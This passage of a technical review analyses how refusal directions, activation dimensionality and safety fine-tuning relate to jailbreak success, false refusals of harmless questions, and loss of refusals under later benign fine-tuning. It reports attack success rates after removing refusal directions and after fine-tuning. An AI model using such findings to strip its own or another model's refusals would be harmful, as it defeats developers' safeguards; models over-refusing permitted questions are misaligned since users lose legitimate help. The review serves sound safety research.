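In Llama 3 8B, they also examined the ten directions found during training. They added each one to the activations for harmless requests and recorded how often the model still answered. Five of the ten reduced this to below 80%, whichever way they had trained the model. By that count, the two versions had the same number of refusal directions. But when Coalson and Hong removed all ten, attack success rose from 0% to only 1% in the version trained with joint blocking, and from 0% to 97% in the other. The number of directions didn't explain this difference. (With a stricter threshold of 10%, the counts were three and one, so the directions weren't equally strong.)

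The near-perfect result after removal is partly a product of the training, because the last round taught the model to refuse with all ten directions blocked. The result also means that the refusals must have depended on something other than those ten directions. Coalson and Hong suggest that this could be a nonlinear mechanism, which a search for linear directions would not find. The last five directions were hardly active on harmful requests, so ten rounds of training didn't produce ten working refusal directions.

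Success rates fell as the number of rounds increased, from 54.8% with none to 1.2% after seven in Gemma 2 2B. But each round also adds more refusal training, which could also explain the decline. The comparison of blocking methods is better evidence because both versions went through the same number of rounds with the same data.

Chance variation between models limits how far such comparisons can be trusted. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The average correlation in these rates was 0.98 between two models built from the same base model, 0.81 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and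 0.78 between models pretrained on different data. So two models with the same pretraining data and safety training can still have noticeably different weaknesses.

A single model's overall failure rate also varied, typically falling 3.4 percentage points away from the average for models pretrained on the same data. If one of two unrelated models had more refusal directions and was a few points safer, the difference in safety could easily come from their pretraining runs. Coalson and Hong largely avoid this problem by comparing versions of the same base model, but their significance tests resample prompts and don't cover the variation between repeated training runs. This omission matters little for a fivefold difference, but it makes the gap of less than half a point between their method and the best alternative even harder to interpret.

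These studies therefore provide some causal evidence that models become harder to jailbreak when they learn to refuse without relying on their existing refusal directions. But none of them changed the number of directions while keeping their strength and independence fixed, so none shows that having more directions makes a model harder to jailbreak.

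## What does safety fine-tuning do to the dimensionality of activations?

Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a change in dimension after safety fine-tuning is informative only if it differs from the change that ordinary fine-tuning produces. Several groups have measured the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, and they disagree about whether dimension rises or falls. There is much less evidence on safety fine-tuning, and nobody seems to have compared local dimension before and after it.

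### Fine-tuning that lowers local dimension

The most detailed measurements are in *Less is More*, which uses a more local version of TwoNN than usual. The researchers randomly pick 60,000 tokens from 7,000 texts in a dataset and find each token's 128 nearest neighbours. They run TwoNN on each neighbourhood and average the results. Most of their measurements come from the last layer.

RoBERTa's local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations after fine-tuning on dialogues, and the fall was visible in every layer. The changes on Reddit comments and Wikipedia text were 0.1 standard deviations or less.

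Two longer experiments tracked the estimated local dimension during training. In the first, a model based on RoBERTa learned to keep track of what a customer wants during a conversation. Its loss on held-out data was lowest after 7,500 batches, which would normally be a reason to stop. But its accuracy kept improving, and the mean local dimension kept falling, until about 25,000 batches. A developer watching the dimension, which can be measured on the training data alone, would have known to continue.

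In the second, BERT learned to sort remarks into seven emotions. The mean local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one epoch (one pass through the training data), then rose to about 8 over the next seven. The loss on held-out data also rose over those seven epochs, a sign that the model was overfitting, or learning details of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. *Less is More* presents the rise in dimension as a way to detect overfitting. The dimension and the loss both started rising after the first measurement in training, so the dimension gave no earlier warning, but it doesn't require labelled held-out data. The overfitting wasn't purely harmful, since the classifier kept getting better at rare emotions until about the third epoch.

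The models are small, and the estimates are sensitive to noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate of RoBERTa's activations shifted the estimates by more than one, compared with a total drop of 2.7 in the emotion task. The researchers interpret only changes relative to the start of a run.

### Fine-tuning that raises dimension

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found a rise in a spectral measure in Tülu 3.1 8B, which its developers made from Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses examples of good answers. The second, direct preference optimisation, uses judgements of which answers are better. The last, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics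 problems.

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 web texts through copies of the model saved during training and calculated the effective rank of the last-token activations in the last layer. The effective rank steadily rose through the first two stages and fell through the third. Developers usually do safety training in the first two stages, so this rise is a reason to doubt that safety fine-tuning generally compresses activations.

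After the third stage, in which dimensionality fell, the model solved more problems than before on a competition set when allowed 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when allowed 256. Its answers had become more reliable but less varied. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many attempts a user can make.

Li and colleagues suggest that the earlier rise reflects memorisation of individual examples, which would make a model less robust on other data. As evidence, they fine-tuned copies of OLMo 2 1B saved at different points in pretraining. Copies with more pretraining did better on held-out examples from the fine-tuning dataset and worse on a different dataset. But this experiment varied the amount of pretraining, so it doesn't test whether the rise in effective rank during fine-tuning caused the loss of robustness. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

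Local estimates of dimension can also rise during fine-tuning. Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B on eight tasks, with 1,000 training examples per task. After every epoch, they ran TwoNN on the activations at the last token of each prompt, including 5,000 held-out prompts, and averaged the estimates over the layers. The dimension sometimes fell early in training but generally rose later. Changes in dimension did not reliably predict accuracy, since some of the largest gains in held-out accuracy came with a fall in dimension.

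They also compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, in which the prompt includes worked examples and the model's parameters stay the same. Across four models and eight tasks, putting five examples in the prompt raised the average dimension by about 13. Four epochs of fine-tuning raised it by only about 0.6, yet fine-tuned models were more accurate on every task. On judging whether a film review is positive, for instance, they scored 94%, compared with 81% for prompts with five examples and 69% for prompts with none.

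The gap of 13 probably arose partly because Janapati and Ji chose the examples at random for each prompt. The prompts then differed in their examples as well as their questions, so the last-token activations could vary in more ways. Random selection can't be the whole explanation, because the dimension stopped rising or fell when they added more than about five or ten examples. They also note that Doimo and colleagues (2024) found the opposite order, with fine-tuned models usually having the higher dimension.

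For safety research, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. If a researcher gave the base model plain requests but added a long system prompt to the safety-trained model's requests, the difference in prompts could easily affect dimensionality more than training did.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Cloud | Training | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Less is More* | All tokens of texts like the training data | One task, small models | Local TwoNN | Falls, sometimes then rises |
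| Janapati and Ji | Last tokens of task prompts | One task, larger models | TwoNN | Sometimes falls, then usually rises |
| Li and colleagues | Last tokens of web text | Example answers and preferences | Effective rank | Rises |
| Li and colleagues | Last tokens of web text | Verifiable rewards | Effective rank | Falls |

The choice of measure can't fully explain why the studies differ, since the first two both use TwoNN but emphasise opposite trends. Li and colleagues found both trends using one measure on one set of texts, so in their case the kind of training must account for the difference.

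The length of training may be the main reason the two TwoNN studies differ. Janapati and Ji trained for 15 epochs and report that their models tended to overfit after about four. In the emotion task, dimensionality also fell briefly and then rose during overfitting. If so, the studies describe the same curve, with one emphasising its beginning and the other its end. But the studies also used different clouds, and all-token and last-token clouds can respond to the same change in opposite ways, as they do when researchers shuffle text.

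Another difference is whether the texts resemble the training data. Li and colleagues used general web text, which is unlike the instructions the model was learning from. *Less is More* reports a comparable result for GPT-2, where fine-tuning on Wikipedia lowered the local dimension on Wikipedia text but raised it on dialogues and Reddit comments. Dimension could therefore fall on text like the training data and rise on all other text. If safety fine-tuning works the same way, the result would depend on whether researchers measured dimension on harmful requests or on ordinary conversation.

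Fine-tuning sometimes hardly changes the measured dimensionality. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Effective rank followed nearly the same curve through the layers in both versions, including a collapse in the last fifth of the network. A researcher who measured only the fine-tuned model might wrongly attribute this collapse to fine-tuning.

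Their method may hide some changes. They averaged the activations over each text and, going by their formula, didn't subtract the overall mean before calculating the effective rank, so a large mean could hide a change in how the activations vary around it. Suppose the activations vary equally along five directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and their mean lies along a sixth direction with a squared length of 100. The effective rank is 5 if the mean is subtracted and 1.3 if it isn't. Zhao and colleagues also found that the base and fine-tuned activations differed most in the final layers, and Li and colleagues took their measurements in the last layer.

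### How repetitive refusals shape activations

Refusals are more similar to one another than most training answers are. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* explains how this similarity could affect the activations.

Let $h$ be the last-layer activation just before the answer begins. Each possible next token $k$ has a fixed vector $w_k$, and the model gives it a probability $p_k$ that depends on how well $w_k$ matches $h$. If the training answer begins with token $r$, the quickest way to lower the loss on that token is to move $h$ in the direction

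$$w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

The first term is the same for every answer that begins with the same token. If all refusals begin with "I", training pushes the activations of all harmful requests towards the same vector. The second term varies with the model's current predictions, so the pushes are similar but not identical.

For the first term, the paper proves that the stable rank of the training targets is $1/f$, where $f$ is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. The stable rank is 1 when every refusal begins with the same token. If half begin with "I" and the rest are spread over fifty other words, it is still only 2, so adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset will barely raise it.

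The connection to earlier layers is weaker. The paper derives a limit on how much each layer can change the stable rank, based on how unevenly the layer stretches different directions. If every layer stretched some directions twice as much as others, the limit would be a factor of 4 per layer, or about a million over ten layers. This limit is far too loose to predict anything, so the evidence that the effect reaches earlier layers comes from measurements in one small model.

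Shifting a group of activations by the same amount can change a spectral measure a great deal while barely changing local dimension. Suppose that harmful and harmless requests start in a single cloud with a variance of 1 along each of 20 directions. Safety fine-tuning then moves the harmful half 10 units along one of these directions. The variance along that direction rises to 26, so the participation ratio of the whole cloud falls from 20 to 2.9 and its effective rank from 20 to 6.8. But each request's nearest neighbours are now in its own half, and the distances within each half haven't changed, so TwoNN gives nearly the same estimate as before. A researcher looking only at the spectral measures would see a collapse in dimensionality, even though the model has separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly.

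Real models separate groups of prompts more clearly after fine-tuning. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions, focusing on a low-dimensional part of the residual stream that it calls the prediction interface. The gap between groups in this part was 0.47 to 1.35 standard deviations in the base models and 1.55 to 1.91 in the tuned ones. The paper concludes that tuning makes more use of existing dimensions instead of adding new ones. The comparison covers instruction tuning in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of refusals.

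### Safety data and false refusals

The main study of safety data is by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*. They began by measuring how repetitive refusals are. In three safety datasets, distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens made up 5%, 10% and 15% of all pairs in the answers, compared with 21% for ordinary instruction data. (Their abstract gives only the lowest of the three.)

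They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures with different shares of safety data. To count false refusals they used XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "smash" an exam. They analysed the activations with a tool they call FlowLens, which takes the last token's activation at every layer for every prompt, pools them into one cloud and applies PCA. Six of their eleven mixtures give the general pattern:

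| Share of safety data | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 63% | 79% | 84% | 82% | 85% | 97% |
| FlowLens score | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Liu and colleagues say that safety data concentrates the variance in a few components and that this causes the false refusals. Their FlowLens score is the cosine of the angle between the direction with the third-largest variance in each model and the corresponding direction in the model trained without safety data. A score of 0.75 means that the direction has turned by about 41 degrees. The score doesn't measure concentration, because a direction can turn without the variance becoming more concentrated. Liu and colleagues also say that the variance along this direction grew with the share of safety data, but the table they refer to contains only the score.

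They chose the third direction because TwoNN gave a dimension of 2.98 for the pooled cloud. This is their only use of a nearest-neighbour estimator, and they don't report how the estimate changes with the share of safety data. Pooling the layers also gives most of the weight to the last few, because the average activation length grows from about 9 to 942 through the network, and squared lengths, which determine the variance, grow about ten-thousandfold.

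Across the eleven mixtures, the score's correlation with false refusals is about −0.94, slightly stronger than the 0.88 correlation between false refusals and the share of safety data. Both the score and false refusals also levelled off between 50% and 70% safety data. This is weak evidence that the score reflects something beyond the amount of safety data, because there are only eleven models and each quantity mostly moves in one direction as that share grows.

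The false refusal rates are puzzling. A model fine-tuned on no safety data refused 63% of harmless questions. When about a tenth of the training data was safety data, the model refused 74% in the first experiment but seems to have refused 49% in another of the paper's experiments, which trained the same base model on the full Tülu 3 mixture. The two experiments used different amounts of training data, which may partly explain the difference. The rates are more useful for comparing models within one experiment than as estimates of how often such models refuse harmless questions.

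Even an accurate measure of the top few directions could miss what matters to the model's behaviour. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 97% to 16%. Removing the top directions instead had little effect.

### Whether the variance penalty shows causation

Changing the concentration directly would give better evidence of a cause. Liu and colleagues tried this by adding a term to the training loss, calculated from the activations in a range of middle layers. The model's score on XSTest then rose from 51% to 86%. If the score is the share of harmless questions answered, false refusals fell from 49% to 14%, which matches the 35-percentage-point improvement in their abstract. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 56% to 89%. Neither model became less safe or noticeably worse at general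 tasks.

The difficulty is that the paper describes the added term in two opposite ways. The abstract says that it "penalizes excessive variance concentration". The formula, written in terms of variances, is

$$-\,\frac{\lambda_1 + \cdots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \cdots + \lambda_d}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, starting with the largest, and $d$ is the number of directions. The fraction is the share of variance in the top $k$ directions. Training makes the loss as small as possible, and because of the minus sign, that means making the share as large as possible. With $k = 1$, variances of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a loss of −0.71, while five equal variances give −0.2, so training would favour the concentrated cloud. The text next to the formula agrees with it, saying that the term encourages variance to concentrate along a few directions.

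If the researchers ran the formula as printed, they reduced false refusals by increasing concentration, which contradicts their explanation of why false refusals happen. If they ran what the abstract describes, the result fits their explanation, but the printed formula has the wrong sign. Their tables don't give the share of variance in the top directions with and without the added term, so readers can't tell which version they ran.

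Even with the sign settled, the experiment wouldn't establish that concentration causes false refusals. The added term changes how the whole model learns, and it also improved refusals of harmful requests, so it probably did more than remove one fault. Another method in the comparison leaves the model's parameters unchanged and alters only how it picks tokens. It raised the XSTest score to 78%, so a large improvement is possible without training the activations into a different shape. The researchers also used XSTest results to help compare strengths and layer ranges for the term, which may have inflated its score on that test.

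A more convincing version would train three copies of the model on the same data, one with the term as printed, one with its sign reversed and one without it. If concentration causes false refusals, the copy with the most concentrated activations should refuse harmless questions most often.

### Compression in reward models

Compression can also affect safety at an earlier point, in the reward model. This is a separate network that scores answers, and developers use its scores to train the assistant. Reward models often learn to favour irrelevant features, such as an answer's length. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to filter these out with an information bottleneck. A reward model of this kind learns to minimise

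$$\text{prediction error} + \beta \times \text{information kept about the input}$$

A larger $\beta$ forces the model to discard more of what it knows about an answer before scoring it.

In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla (2026) examined what such a bottleneck discards. They trained reward models on safety preferences and used sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many separate features, to compare the activations just before and after the bottleneck. The bottleneck completely removed the irrelevant features, but it also weakened the safety-relevant ones. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the standard models had a higher average score than the bottlenecked model with the best $\beta$. Liu and Shukla conclude that the bottleneck produces a model that specializes in safety but is worse at judging answers in general.

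This compresses information, which needn't lower the dimension. Bottlenecks of this type usually add random noise to the activations, and noise raises nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension. The result also concerns a model that scores answers, and doesn't show what happens inside an assistant trained on those scores. Still, the same compression clearly removed both features that developers wanted to lose and part of what they wanted to keep. A single measure of total compression would not distinguish the wanted losses from the unwanted ones.

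The same problem arises with refusals. Suppose safety fine-tuning draws every request the model refuses into a tight, low-dimensional group. The training has worked if the group contains only harmful requests, but the model refuses too much if the group also contains harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process. The dimension measured on harmful requests would fall equally in both cases. Measuring it on harmless questions that sound dangerous would help, but a fall there could mean either that the model refuses them or that it has learned to answer them all in the same helpful way, much as RoBERTa's dimension fell on the dialogues it had learned to predict. To tell which, a developer would have to check whether the model answers the questions.

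## Does dimensionality warn that later fine-tuning will remove refusals?

Companies often train a safety-trained model again to adapt it to their own work, and afterwards it may refuse fewer harmful requests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues were among the first to demonstrate this, in 2023. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) recounts that training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples with no openly toxic content made it highly compliant with harmful instructions. Training on harmless instruction data also reduced safety, by as much as 25%.

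Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained eight chat models on five harmless datasets, making 138 fine-tuned copies. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, weakened refusals in every model, while school mathematics problems and medical questions mostly left them intact. Repeating the same training with a different random seed typically changed the result by 5 points, and once by 26, so no forecast based only on the model and the dataset can be exact.

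Some losses of refusals are much larger. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that training on 100 harmless examples raised one model's attack success rate from 0% to 85.7%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 66% to 52%.

### The theory of alignment collapse

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, from February 2026, proposes that training on an unrelated task can damage safety because the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, follow a curved path. The path can start out harmless and then bend towards the directions that matter for safety. The paper offers this explanation because random changes to the weights should rarely disturb safety. Earlier experiments had found that safety depends on a small fraction of the weights, and in a space with billions of dimensions, a random change is almost perpendicular to any few chosen directions.

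The theory measures safety by the average log probability that the model gives to the answers it ought to give, such as refusals of harmful requests. It assumes that safety training has already made the model's answer probabilities exactly what the developer wanted, although an appendix relaxes this. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights then does damage of about

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

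where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the answer probabilities respond to a change in each direction. Collapse follows under three conditions:

1. $F$ is large along only a few directions, which are the ones that matter for safety.
2. At first, the new training moves the weights almost perpendicular to these sensitive directions.
3. As the weights change, the path turns towards the sensitive directions.

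A model with only two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how this works. Suppose both start at zero, only changes in $y$ damage safety, and the new task's loss is $-x - xy$. At the start, raising $x$ lowers the loss, while changing $y$ has no effect. Once $x$ is above zero, raising $y$ also lowers the loss, so training begins to raise $y$. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $t^2/2$. If the damage is $y^2/2$, it grows as $t^4/8$.

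The general argument is similar. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss at the starting weights $\theta^*$, and let $H$ be the matrix of its second derivatives. Early in training,

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3)$$

The second condition means that the first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions. The third condition requires $Hg$ to have a component of at least $\gamma$ along them, weighted by each direction's sensitivity. The weighted movement along these directions is therefore about $\gamma t^2/2$, and the damage is about $\gamma^2 t^4/8$, which is the fourth-power law.

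The proof has a gap. The formula for damage is an approximation whose error can grow as $t^3$, and the proof subtracts this error from the term in $t^4$. Just after training starts, $t^3$ is much larger than $t^4$, so the result can be negative and guarantees nothing. The law could still be true, as it is in the two-weight example, but the proof doesn't establish it for real models.

The experiments also don't test the fourth-power law, because they don't track the damage over time. Cao and colleagues did track it in some of their runs, and after 25 of 200 training steps, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 of its final 22 percentage points. If the law held for a whole run, only one part in 4,096 of the damage would have occurred by then. The law applies only to the start of training and to damage measured in log probabilities, so this result doesn't refute it. But it suggests that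 much of the damage happens outside the period the law describes, or for other reasons.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* calls the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under its conditions. Whether a real model meets the third condition is unknown, because testing it requires second derivatives that the researchers found too computationally demanding. They tested the first condition by estimating $F$ from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. However, if each answer contributed one gradient, the estimate could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues for any model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* has better evidence, because it compares safety with another ability using the same number of examples. The largest eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured total for safety and 27% for science questions.

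The other experiment comes closer to prediction. The researchers trained two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, $\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$, from compressed weight changes. When they trained all the weights, the more damaging datasets generally had higher scores. The exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected for being harmful. Training on these examples raised Llama 3.2 3B's average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, but their overlap score didn't stand out from those of harmless datasets.

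The score also failed to track harm under low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. In two of the LoRA runs, Llama's harmfulness didn't rise, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't inevitably cause damage.

A developer can calculate the overlap score only after training the model, because the formula contains $\Delta\theta$, the change that training has made. By then, the developer could test whether the model still refuses. The score therefore can't be used to assess risk in advance from the dataset and $F$ alone, although the researchers present it that way.

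A spectral measure of the weight change has also done poorly as a warning. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) reports that a detector based on the weight change's participation ratio flagged only 3 of 14 failed attempts to restore a model's refusals.

### Dimensions of weights and of activations

The few sensitive directions in this theory are in weight space, while local dimension describes activations, which depend on both the weights and the text. The sensitive directions and the local dimension can change independently.

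Suppose a layer receives points spread over a plane and multiplies their second coordinate by a weight $s$. When $s$ is 0, the outputs lie on a line. Changing $s$ to 1 spreads them over a plane, so a change along a single weight direction doubles the dimension of the activations. Rotating all the outputs might change nearly every weight in the layer, but it would preserve the distances between outputs and therefore every nearest-neighbour estimate of their dimension.

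An appendix to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* connects the two spaces. For a $d \times d$ weight matrix, it assumes that the layer's outputs and the error signals used in training both lie in the same $r$ directions. The rank of $F$ for that matrix is then at most $r \times d$. With $r = 10$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the limit is 40,960 out of about 16.8 million weight directions.

This link doesn't extend to local dimension, because $r$ counts the directions of a flat space that contains all the activations, and a winding curve can need many such directions even though its local dimension is one. The result also doesn't show whether the dimension of activations will change before refusals fail.

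Confusingly, "intrinsic dimension" is also the name of a property of fine-tuning. Chunyuan Li and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues later applied it to language models. They wrote the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d)$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the original weights, $\theta_d$ is a shorter list of $d$ trainable numbers, and $P$ converts these into a change to the full set. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that lets the model reach a chosen level of performance, often 90% of what it achieves when all its weights are trainable.

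*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this measure to compare ways of teaching Gemma 3 4B to solve school mathematics problems. Learning to give the answer alone took 5.2 billion trainable numbers, while learning to write a short program first took 1.5 million. (The larger figure can exceed the size of the model because LoRA represents each correction as a product of two matrices.) Across 14 ways of writing the solutions, those with lower intrinsic dimension tended to have higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.93).

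| Quantity | What it counts | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension | Directions in which activations vary near a point | About 10 to 40 |
| Rank of $F$ for safety | Weight directions that strongly affect safe answers | 8 in *When Safety Routing Breaks* |
| Intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning | Trainable numbers needed to learn a task | 1.5 million to 5.2 billion |

A researcher could define the intrinsic dimension of losing refusals as the smallest number of trainable parameters with which fine-tuning removes them. But measuring it would require removing the refusals many times, so it could describe how easily a model loses its refusals but not predict this with little compute.

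Some evidence suggests that restricting the trainable directions slows the loss of refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on 100 examples raised one model's attack success rate from 0% to 85.7%, while training it on the same examples with LoRA raised the rate to 24.5%. With 5,000 examples, the rates were 74.8% without LoRA and 58.8% with it. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so the number of directions may not be the only cause of the difference.

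The same work gives an example of weight geometry changing while activations keep much of their information. After training on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue of $F$ in part of the last layer rose about elevenfold for safety and by about a fifth for science questions. The activations still favoured words typical of refusals, but they now favoured words typical of compliance even more. Starting the answer with an apology reduced attack success in one fine-tuned model from 59.6% to 2.1%. Training had probably not erased the model's information about harmful requests, since those few words could hardly have restored it.

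### Similarity between the two sets of training data

A different approach compares the safety training data with the data a customer wants to fine-tune on. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tests whether safety training is more fragile when the two are alike. The researchers represented each training example by its last-token activation in the final layer of a model without safety training, and compared examples by cosine similarity.

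For each later task, the researchers selected three equally large sets of safety examples, made up of those most similar to the task, those least similar, and a random selection. They trained a separate copy of a base model on each set together with general instruction data, then fine-tuned each copy on the later task. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model judged unsafe after this fine-tuning, for sets of 5,000 examples. The last column gives the result for all 7,774 examples.

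| Model and later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, dialogue summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, explicitly harmful examples | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 64.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, dialogue summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

The abstract's claim that low similarity reduces harmfulness "by up to 10.33%" refers to the last row and is in percentage points. Part of that gap may have existed before the later training, because the 13-billion-parameter models started with average harmfulness rates, across the four tasks, of 16.7% with the most similar data and 10.3% with the least similar. The 7-billion-parameter models had nearly equal starting rates, so their smaller gaps of 3 to 5 points on harmless tasks are cleaner evidence. The effect was reversed for explicitly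 harmful examples.

In every row of the table, using all the safety data worked better than using only the 5,000 examples least similar to the later task, so the amount of safety training seems to matter more than its similarity to that task. Similarity still has a clear advantage as a predictor because a developer can calculate it before the later training starts, but the calculation requires the safety data, which companies often keep private.

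Comparing gradients gives another partial warning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful data. Training on them gave an attack success rate of 54%, compared with 83% for 100 random examples. A developer who treated the selected examples as safe would still have lost most of the model's refusals.

### What activations show before, during and after

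No published study appears to have measured the local dimension of activations before or during later fine-tuning and related it to lost refusals. The nearest result, in an appendix to *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), uses a spectral measure. The researchers ranked training examples by how much they expected each to damage safety. They trained one copy of a model on the top 1,000 and another on the bottom 1,000. For each copy, they calculated the matrix $W$ that Pan and colleagues used to predict a model's new activations from its old ones. In Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the effective rank of $W$ in the deeper layers was higher for the copy trained on the more damaging examples.

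This difference was measured after training, and its cause is uncertain. The top-ranked examples tend to have much longer answers. In Alpaca, the top-ranked examples for Llama 3 averaged 354 tokens, compared with 47 for the bottom-ranked ones, so the damaged copies probably had more text to learn from. The interpretation also depends on whether the calculation used $W$ or, like Pan and colleagues, $W - I$. The identity matrix $I$ has the highest possible effective rank, so a higher rank for $W$ could mean that training changed the activations less.

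The best attempt at a forecast from activations is by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, who score a model before anyone fine-tunes it. In each layer, they find the direction along which activations vary much more in the safety-trained model than in its base model. They measure how well this direction separates harmful from harmless requests, as the gap $d_\ell$ between the two averages divided by the spread. The score is

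$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,(1 - |c_\ell|)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $c_\ell$ is the cosine between this direction and the refusal direction. A high score is supposed to indicate fragile refusals. It doesn't count dimensions, so even a perfect forecast would not show that dimension predicts failure.

The researchers then trained models on up to 200 harmless examples. Among the models that were safe at the start, the one with the lowest score complied with the fewest harmful requests after training on all 200. This is encouraging but very weak evidence, because the experiment covered at most seven models, and a meaningless score would have had at least a one-in-seven chance of being lowest for that same model. The score also tends to be higher for models with more layers, because it sums over layers instead of averaging.

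The stable rank in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* is another measure taken before an attack, but the paper doesn't test whether a low value makes refusals easier to lose in later training.

Cao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a change in activations accompanies the loss of refusals. They trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned copies. At the last token of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in all 138 copies. At the last formatting marker before the answer, the gap between the two kinds of request, relative to their spread, shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in copies with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the other copies. Across all the copies, those with a smaller remaining gap tended to show a larger rise in harmful compliance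 (rank correlation −0.87).

The gap also shrank early. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, it had fallen to 50% of its original size by step 25, close to its final 45%, when less than half of the rise in compliance had occurred. A developer tracking the gap might therefore stop training in time to preserve some refusals. But compliance had already risen by 9 points, so the gap would be detecting a failure that had begun. To be a useful warning, the gap would also have to be clearly larger at step 25 in runs that go on to keep their refusals.

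Anyone measuring local dimension this way would have to choose the token carefully, because two positions in the same prompt suggested opposite effects of training. They would also need a control. Cao and colleagues trained another classifier to separate long requests from short ones, and its gap at the last formatting marker also shrank, to 72% where refusals survived and 58% where they weakened. Fine-tuning evidently disturbs many features at that position, so a change in dimension there might have little to do with safety.

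Local dimension would also have to be more useful than a measure that takes much less computation. *GradShield* (2026) tracks how much higher a model scores "I", the usual first word of a refusal, than "Sure" as the first word of its answer. In three models, this gap began to shrink at the point in training when attack success began to rise. The measure therefore gives no advance warning, but it requires only the model's scores for two words.

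## What test would show that local dimension predicts failure?

A convincing test would measure local dimension in many models during training, use it to forecast how often attacks will succeed later, and check the forecasts on models and attacks that were not used to choose the measure. A small group could run it on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The main difficulties are finding enough independent models and scoring the attacks reliably.

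### Which models to use

Several developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, of their model after each stage of training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists checkpoints for the OLMo, Tülu and Zephyr families, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a newer family released with its training data. These checkpoints are useful for trying out the method, but there are too few for the main test. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, used 21 released checkpoints that came from only seven base models.

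The published checkpoints are also too far apart in training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* found that OLMo 2 1B had a working refusal direction by the end of supervised fine-tuning and that its orientation changed little afterwards, so a researcher with only one checkpoint per stage would not see the direction form.

Even the documented base weights of a safety-trained model need checking. Chang and colleagues found that the published fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B started from a different branch of the pretraining run than the base weights named in its documentation. This could matter because *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that branches differing only in their final pretraining data can refuse differently after identical later training.

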